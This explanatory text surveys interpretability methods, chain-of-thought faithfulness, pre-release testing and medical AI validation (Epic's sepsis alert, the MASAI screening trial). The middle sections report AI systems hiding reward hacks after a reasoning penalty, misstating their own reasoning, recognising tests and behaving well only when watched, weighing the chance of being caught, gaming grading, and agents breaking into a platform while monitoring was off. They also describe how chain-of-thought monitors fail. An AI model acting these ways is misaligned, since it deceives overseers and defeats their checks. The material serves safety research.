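They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each possible match with an interchange intervention, in which they ran the network on one pair of inputs, copied the values of certain neurons into a run on another pair, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons that passed perfectly, including matches for both algorithms.

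Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations, counted as circuit readings, from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, probably because it left fewer spare parts of the network for each task. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

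These counts exaggerate the disagreement. In one of the XOR networks, two of the algorithms that passed were

NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B))

The second formula is the first rewritten by a standard rule of logic, and both can be matched to the same two neurons, with yes and no swapped, so most people would call them one explanation. But either formula could also be matched to a different pair of neurons, and that difference would matter to a researcher who wanted to know which neuron to switch off.

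*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how such ambiguity arises, and sometimes how to remove it, with an even smaller network. An input X is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because they are the same size. Setting a neuron to 1 while the input is 0 does help:

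| Test with X = 0 | Real network | Predicted by circuit A | Predicted by circuit B | Predicted by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons gets every row right. The right experiment was obvious here, but in a large network a backup route may be active for some inputs and not others, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

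The same ambiguity exists in real language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the network's total, and shared only 96. Both gave the right answer every time.

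Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit should count as one valid mechanism among many, but their results suggest some caution about what "valid" means. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though over 90% of the second circuit remained. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the network interferes with it. A circuit that can do a task with everything else switched off may play a different role when the whole network is running.

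### Refusal at three causal levels

Interpretability researchers have a great advantage over the doctors in the pneumonia project because they can switch off part of a network, run it again, and repeat this thousands of times without harming anyone. This lets them make causal claims that most data about the world could not support, as long as the claims are about the model and match the experiment.

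Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims by Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request. In an illustration with invented numbers, a researcher gives a model 200 prompts, of which it refuses half, and records whether a certain internal signal is strong or weak for each prompt.

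| Signal | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 | 10 |
| Weak | 10 | 90 |

The signal predicts refusal, since P(refusal | weak) is 10% and P(refusal | strong) is 90%, but this association does not yet show that the signal produces refusals. An earlier layer might detect violent words and influence both the signal and, by a separate route, the decision to refuse. The detection of violent words would then be a confounder inside the network.

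An ablation tests this. The researcher forces the signal to be weak for all 200 prompts, and the model now refuses 80 of them:

P(refusal | do(weak)) = 80/200 = 40%

Weakening the signal reduced refusals from 50% to 40%, whereas someone who took the association for an effect would have expected 10%. The experiment supports the claim that weakening this signal reduces refusals on prompts like these, but it doesn't show that the signal is the refusal mechanism. Even eliminating every refusal wouldn't show that, because other interventions might do the same. We also can't tell from the experiment what will happen with a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

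The counterfactual concerns a single prompt. Suppose the model answered a request for malware disguised as a homework exercise, and its signal was weak. The researcher can test whether a strong signal would have made the model refuse by running the same prompt again with the signal forced to be strong. The result applies only to this prompt unless the researcher also has some account of how the model works.

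A researcher who has a network's weights and removes any randomness from its output can run it twice on the same input, changing only one number, and see what difference the change makes. Joshi and colleagues' view that most counterfactual claims about models are hard to verify therefore seems too pessimistic for precisely specified changes. It is more convincing for claims in human terms, such as "if the model had recognised the danger, it would have refused", because the researcher would have to know which change in the numbers amounts to recognising danger.

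### Choosing what to compare an ablation with

Even a well-run ablation can give the wrong impression of what a group of neurons contributes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. A researcher might conclude that the selected neurons store facts about capitals.

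Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals. If the neurons had held information about Paris, this should have caused errors, but the preference barely changed. The neurons produced nearly the same output for every question, and the model depended on that constant output.

Another of Yavuz's experiments follows up a demonstration from Cammarata's essay, in which a large model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* but answered "Simba" after 18 neurons were removed. Yavuz reproduced this kind of effect in three smaller models with groups of 12 neurons. Yavuz asked the models who killed the father of the film's main character, then replaced the neurons' values with those from a simpler question, who the main character is. The models' preference shifted from Scar to Simba.

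Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. Four neurons were enough to change the Lion King answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across all the questions, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. These were mostly cases where the model had been less sure of its original answer. Showing that removing 18 neurons changes an answer therefore proves that the group matters, but it doesn't show that all 18 are necessary or that no others would have the same effect.

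### Stating the assumptions

Economists often face the same gap between evidence and causal claims, and their papers usually state the assumptions meant to close it. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want interpretability researchers to do the same. None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section listing such assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a good score, such as a measure of how closely a circuit reproduces the model, as support for a causal claim without explaining why. Three more did so in part. The two that kept scores separate from causal claims were both critiques of existing methods.

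Lin and Liu summarise their complaint as "validation is not identification". Two rival circuits can both pass every test.

A larger audit of 30 papers again found no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how strictly the researchers applied their criteria. This audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the people who classified the papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and so could not have found a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample of ten was also hand-picked, so neither audit shows how common the problem is in the field.

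The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu propose that authors should:

1. State in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or reporting an association.
2. Name the strategy that connects the evidence to the causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is wrong, or a description of a result that would count against it.
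5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Researchers found an early circuit in GPT-2 using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. The rule would have required them to state that the circuit included every relevant route and that their interventions did not activate a dormant one. A year later, other researchers showed that a related type of intervention could activate a dormant route. Lin and Liu think the rule would have led people to consider this possibility sooner. They acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to watch for this.

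### When an intervention that works is enough

Engineers can object that they don't need to know whether an explanation is unique if the intervention works. Nanda's team takes roughly this view. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge impressive successes, such as helping grandmasters improve with concepts extracted from a chess program. Méloux and colleagues also say a unique explanation may be unnecessary when the goal is to predict or control a model. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that describe what an intervention did and avoid causal language.

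The objection is sound for conditions that someone has tested. Whether the intervention will work under other conditions depends partly on the routes to the behaviour that it leaves unchanged. Suppose that in a larger version of the two-neuron network, B is inactive on every test prompt. Switching off A stops the behaviour in every test, but the behaviour returns when a new kind of prompt activates B.

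It also depends on whether the data separated the intended concept from others that accompany it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method trained on these texts can find a direction that mixes the two, but not one for sentiment alone. If all the cheerful texts were about holidays, steering towards "cheerful" could work well on travel writing but produce odd results in a medical letter.

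Yavuz's groups of neurons show that an intervention can work on one question but have little effect on others. The effects carried over well to rephrasings of the same question. On other questions, the same neurons typically shifted the model's preference by 9–18% of the amount needed to change its answer, compared with 150–190% on the original question. An engineer could use such a group to correct one answer, but not to change how the model reasons about films or capitals.

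Continued measurement can make up for a missing explanation if failures are frequent and visible. If an intervention that reduces rude replies stops working, users will soon complain. Users won't provide this warning when an intervention meant to prevent rare deception fails, so its designers need some reason beyond past success to expect it to transfer.

### Checks for a claim about a model's parts

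These studies suggest some practical checks, most of which cost little compared with training a model:

- **Random-network baseline.** Run the whole method on randomised versions of the network and report the difference. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered, and keeping the embeddings tests what the later layers added. Twenty random versions are enough to reach p = 1/21, or just under 0.05.
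- **Rival hypotheses.** Look for another circuit that passes the same tests, as Chen and colleagues did, and report all the circuits that remain. For an ablation, compare the effect of zeros with that of values from other inputs.
- **Stated uncertainty.** Repeat the analysis with other prompts, random starting points and settings, and give the range of results. A circuit that appears in only half of the repeats is a much weaker finding than one that always appears.
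- **New inputs.** Fix the explanation first, then test it on rephrasings, on different questions and on the kinds of input for which someone intends to use it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose aim is to generate hypotheses. It also warns engineers that a usefulness benchmark without a random baseline can mislead them.

Comparison with an untrained network matters more for some of the evidence about neurons than for the rest. Tigges and colleagues asked a model to judge from a description whether a neuron would fire, but a neuron in an untrained network could also have scored well on this test if it responded to a single word. In their other test, they switched a neuron off, and estimates based on its description repaired most of the damage. This test is harder to pass by accident, because an untrained network predicts text so badly that switching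 off one of its neurons does no meaningful damage.

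## Language models that explain their own answers

Anyone can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which is much easier than running experiments on its neurons. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared one such explanation from Claude 3.5 Haiku with what they could trace inside the model and found that the two did not match.

The researchers used attribution graphs to trace how the model added 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other found only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

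When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph showed the two parallel paths instead. According to the researchers, Haiku learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its predictions were right, so nothing forced the explanation to match the method.

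A graph shows only part of what a model computes, so the researchers also tested the digit path by intervention. The same table feature was active when Haiku completed the year in a journal citation, which involved adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. The model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, it predicted 1998, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9. Haiku's explanation about carrying has no such support, and in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is plausible but not faithful.

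### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku described its addition after it had answered. Many models now write out their reasoning first, in a chain of thought. This text is more plausibly part of the computation, because the model uses it as input while producing the rest of its reply, but it can still misrepresent the model's internal processes.

The Anthropic researchers found both accurate and inaccurate explanations in Haiku's answers. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote that it had worked from the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it had. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku could not work out. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph suggested that it had guessed.

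In another version of the cosine problem, the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine it had calculated. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written reasoning changed to reach the new number. In the square-root problem, the model got 8 as the square root of 64 whatever the user suggested.

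### Influences that models leave out

Researchers have run many versions of a test that needs no access to a model's internals. They ask a question with and without a planted hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. If the model gives the hinted answer only when the hint is present, the hint influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Studies from 2023 and 2025 found that models often left such hints out.

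The problem also arises without the hints that *Lie to Me* and similar studies plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary yes-or-no questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model argues for the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, it might argue for "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

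The most recent measurements, from October 2026, concern what models tell their users. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models general-knowledge questions with a user's suggested answer, and told each model to end its reply by naming any information it had relied on. To test whether the suggestion mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model followed it but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats, and as not influential if the model rejected it or gave the suggested answer in at least three repeats.

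Nine of the eleven models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. The other two did so more often, but they also credited suggestions that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues therefore score the models by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of the others, for a score of ½ × (0.71 + (1 − 0.65)) = 0.53. GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%, for a score of 0.66, and no model scored higher. A model that always or never credited the user would score 0.5.

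Models can learn to report more accurately what influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on the models' own replies, after correcting the final line of each reply to match the results of the repeat test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. In a more mixed set of cases, one of the trained models was still wrong about one time in six. Training on user suggestions alone made the models' reports about other kinds of information less accurate. Deleting a suggestion and asking again a few times can give better evidence of whether it changed an answer than the model's own report.

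Zhou and colleagues based these figures only on the final reply, so the figures should not be read as rates for hidden reasoning. A model can acknowledge an influence in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer. A model they trained to acknowledge influences in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but 0.50, no better than chance, in the reply that a user would see.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

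Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google released its model Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that was meant to penalise reward hacks, which are ways of getting a good grade without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that only works on the test cases. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

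Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reader who saw only the first figure would wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked.

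To see how these numbers fit together, suppose a batch of tasks contained 1,000 hacks at the start, and the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs of hacking.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Hacks that the model did not mention would have quadrupled. Even a monitor that detected every mention would have shown a 10% fall in hacking while hacking actually rose by about a quarter. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have been much further off, because those words became rarer much faster than the mentions did.

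Suppose a model scores 6 points on average for an honest attempt and 10 for a hack, but loses 5 if it mentions the hack. A hack it mentions then scores 5, less than an honest attempt, while a hack it doesn't mention still scores 10. Training favours whatever scores highest, so the penalty teaches the model to hide its hacks rather than to stop hacking.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first. The first run was small and was not part of any production model, so its exact rates are weak evidence about Argon itself. Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

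Other companies have made similar mistakes. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the written reasoning during part of the training of some recent models, and said that it still aims to prevent this. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the research organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that the models' reasoning had remained informative. It was more critical of Anthropic, reporting in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second separate incident at the company. Showing the reasoning to a grader can do less damage than it did in Google's run, depending on what the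 grader rewards, but outsiders can't tell from the reasoning alone how much damage it did.

### When written reasoning is useful evidence

Despite these failures, written reasoning has exposed a lot of bad behaviour. OpenAI found that its reasoning models often wrote in plain words that they were going to cheat. Reading the reasoning is more practical than checking the work itself, because a person can't realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. In OpenAI's experiments, the weaker model GPT-4o was far better at detecting cheating by the stronger o3-mini when it could read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

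The evidence from a model's written reasoning is best when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing. A standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a model solves 90% of a set of problems when it can write and 5% when it must answer at once, the text must be contributing to the answer for most of these problems. Planning a long cyberattack in secret would probably also take many steps, so a monitor reading the text would have a good chance of seeing some of them.

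Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, and checking whether the answer changes. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was using that step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it without using that step, or it may have detected the mistake. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes such experiments on Claude models and reports that faithfulness varies with the task.

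A model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out what matters most. For example, it might write out every step of a calculation without mentioning that it chose the method to please the user. *Lie to Me* therefore distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect the behaviour of interest. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) studies two small open models answering multiple-choice questions with planted hints. In some cases, the models gave the hinted answer only when they could write out their reasoning, so they had not simply settled on an answer and justified it afterwards. Monitoring was still imperfect in these cases.

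Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for relying on written reasoning:

1. The model writes its reasoning down and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text matches what the model computes.
4. A monitor that reads the text catches harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor does better with the text than with the model's actions alone.

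They present these as a chain, so the reasoning becomes unreliable if any one link breaks. In 2026 the link that depends on models needing to write out their reasoning was getting weaker. In September, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its model GPT-6 Astra, which could do many more tasks than its predecessors without any written reasoning. According to press reports, Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google found Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still described Argon's reasoning as legible and informative.

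*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that reasoning can become less informative even when no one grades it. The same network writes the reasoning and the graded answer, so habits that training rewards in the answer may spread to the reasoning. A company therefore has to keep measuring how informative its models' reasoning is, even if it never penalises that reasoning.

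### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers can observe a model's behaviour instead of asking the model about it. They put the model in situations where it could deceive or cheat, and count how often it does. This works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real tasks, recognises a share a of the tests, and always behaves well in those. The rate that testers see is then

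observed rate = (1 − a) × r

If r is 8% and the model recognises 95% of the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of them. A run of 200 tests would probably turn up one case or none.

A perfect result is just as hard to interpret. If 3,000 tests produce no misbehaviour, testers can be 95% confident that the rate of misbehaviour in tests is below about 0.1%. If the model never recognises tests, the same limit applies to r. If it recognises 90% of them, r could be as high as 1%, and if it recognises 99%, r could be 10%. If it recognises every test, r could have any value. More tests of the same kind would not help, just as more customer records could not show the effect of a discount when nobody had recorded the customers' needs.

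Training may encourage this kind of difference between tests and real use. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and pays a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. As an invented example, let the mission be worth 10 points and the penalty be 20. The agent completes the mission half the time if it follows the rules and 90% of the time if it doesn't, and the monitor catches a violation with probability d. Following the rules earns 5 points on average, and breaking them earns

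9 − 20 × d

The agent therefore does better by breaking the rules whenever d is below 0.2. Violations are likely to be caught in safety training but usually aren't in training on ordinary tasks, so an agent that can tell the two apart does best by following the rules only in safety training. Baum concludes that such training may not be enough to make an agent safe elsewhere. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how many existing models have learned to behave this way.

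Some models consider whether anyone is checking. OpenAI published the reasoning of a model that had been instructed not to use code for its calculations. The model considered using code anyway and noted that there was no penalty, but decided to comply because someone could inspect the conversation and find the code. A tester who looked only at its behaviour would have concluded that the model follows instructions, whereas the written reasoning showed that its obedience might depend on the chance of being caught.

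A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, in which case researchers could detect this only by measuring its internal activity. For example, when researchers used steering to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signal for being in a test, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. We can't be sure that this is the rate in real use, because changing a model's internal activity could disturb its behaviour in other ways. Researchers can check for this by making random changes of the same size. If the rate stays near zero under those changes, the weakened test signal is a much more likely explanation for the rise.

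### Combining the evidence before release

Developers publish pre-release assessments in documents called system cards or safety reports. In 2025 and 2026, some assessments combined tests of behaviour with written reasoning and internal measurements. Anthropic, for example, used internal measurements on Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Google's report on Argon covers cheating and overreach, the model's awareness of being evaluated, and deliberate underperformance to hide a dangerous ability. Outside organisations did some of the testing. The section on loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a model, lists the key assumptions behind its findings, much as Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do. Dragan and Popa write that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game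 its grading.

Several kinds of evidence are better than one mainly when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer has three checks, each of which misses 30 out of 100 harmful acts. If the misses are unrelated, about three acts will escape all three checks (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%), but if every check misses the same 30 acts, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed. Tests of behaviour and written reasoning could easily fail together, because a model that recognises a test might behave well and write only what a grader wants to read. Internal measurements are less exposed to this problem, since nobody has trained the model to make them look good, but they only cover signals that researchers have learned to find.

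When the checks agree, they support a limited claim, such as "this version of the model did not sabotage its monitoring in these situations, and our methods would have caught most attempts". Developers need separate evidence for the second half of that claim, which they can get by training a model to misbehave in a known way and counting how often their checks catch it. Without that evidence, a clean result could mean that the model is safe or that the checks are weak. Even with it, the claim does not extend to later versions or to situations unlike the tests.

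Outsiders can rarely check these claims. Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about written reasoning with five indicators, one for each condition. Each indicator appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company covered all five. The companies mostly used private tests and different methods, so nobody could repeat the results or compare them reliably. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outside evaluators access to the full reasoning and to details of the model's design. They also doubt that disclosure is enough, because OpenAI released Astra even though it had itself reported the decrease in monitorability.

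Monitoring also has to be switched on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later said its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught them, but it was not running.

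## A sepsis alert and a breast-screening system tested without being opened

A language model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. A model that only turns patient records or images into scores doesn't have this problem, so hospitals can learn a lot about it from its outputs alone. How much they learn depends on how the test is designed, as two widely used medical systems show.

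### An alert for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It was a form of logistic regression, the readable method that the pneumonia researchers had preferred to a neural network, so it was opaque mainly because it was proprietary.

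Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of their own patients, whose records Epic had not used. The AUC was 0.63. Their hospital sent an alert when a score reached 6, with these results:

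| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of cases it detected, was therefore 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they would need 109 checks per case if they checked at every alert for sepsis in the next four hours. The model flagged patients who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 cases.

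In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains the gap between the two AUCs. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors miss some cases.

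Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low and would produce false alarms. A low threshold doesn't explain the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Other improvements in care could also explain that reduction.

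### Scores that followed the doctors' suspicion

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the model's performance three times, changing only which of its predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Cases detected | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
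| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could just mean that a doctor had already acted. Like the chest drain in an X-ray, the antibiotic order is a shortcut that the model can use only after its prediction has lost most of its value.

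Part of the drop occurs because less information about a patient is available early in a stay. To estimate this part, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that the model depended on the orders, but neither model was much use before doctors suspected sepsis.

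The researchers found this without examining the coefficients. They could have learned from the formula that antibiotics were an input, but not how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made too late to help.

### The replacement model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis alert in August 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version predicts better than the old one, but it combines many small decision trees and uses 66 inputs, so it would be harder to interpret even if Epic published it.

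*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis, the new version had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

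These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance. Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. Most alerts were still false. With thresholds set to detect 60% of cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

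The AUC also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, using the new version without local adjustment. The AUC was 0.86 with one score per patient but averaged 0.62 with a fresh assessment every hour.

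The usual method uses one score per patient, the highest from the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient never had sepsis, from the whole stay. Eight hours contain 32 scores, but the typical patient without sepsis stayed for only 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19, and so had fewer chances of a false alarm. The method also leaves out false alarms that a sepsis patient set off days earlier, although nurses and doctors still receive them. When alerts were counted hour by hour, there were 24 false ones for every true one.

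Hospitals often mute further alerts for a few hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct alerts.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial tested a different arrangement, in which software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

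Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, and later excluded 19 of them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, gives the results of the screening itself:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
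|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists detected 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. 

The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. If the single readings had missed more tumours, interval cancers would have increased. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is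 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if the trial could rule out its being more than 20% worse than the old arrangement. The interval's upper limit of 1.18 narrowly meets that condition. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial has not shown that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI support, 82 against 93, but chance could easily produce that difference.

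Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the following two years. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would have been only about 33. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore have gone undiagnosed for at least two years. Some would have grown until the next screening, and finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm. The additional invasive tumours were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which fits early detection, but telling these possibilities apart will take longer follow-up.

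### What each design can establish

The sepsis validations show how well a model predicts in a new place, but not whether patients do better because of it. Doctors might ignore a good alert, or a mediocre one might prompt busy staff to check for infection. Wong and colleagues state that their study was not designed to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths.

MASAI supports a causal claim. Because chance decided which women got AI-supported reading, the two groups should have been alike in age, breast density and everything else, including factors that nobody recorded. No confounder can then explain the difference, except by bad luck, and in Pearl's notation

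P(cancer detected | do(AI-supported reading)) = 0.0064

P(cancer detected | do(standard double reading)) = 0.0050

The claim is about using the software, the rule for assigning readers and the radiologists together. The trial can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks on the image. It also doesn't show how the software computes a score or what causes breast cancer. Erasing a suspicious speck from the image might lower the score, but it wouldn't remove the tumour.

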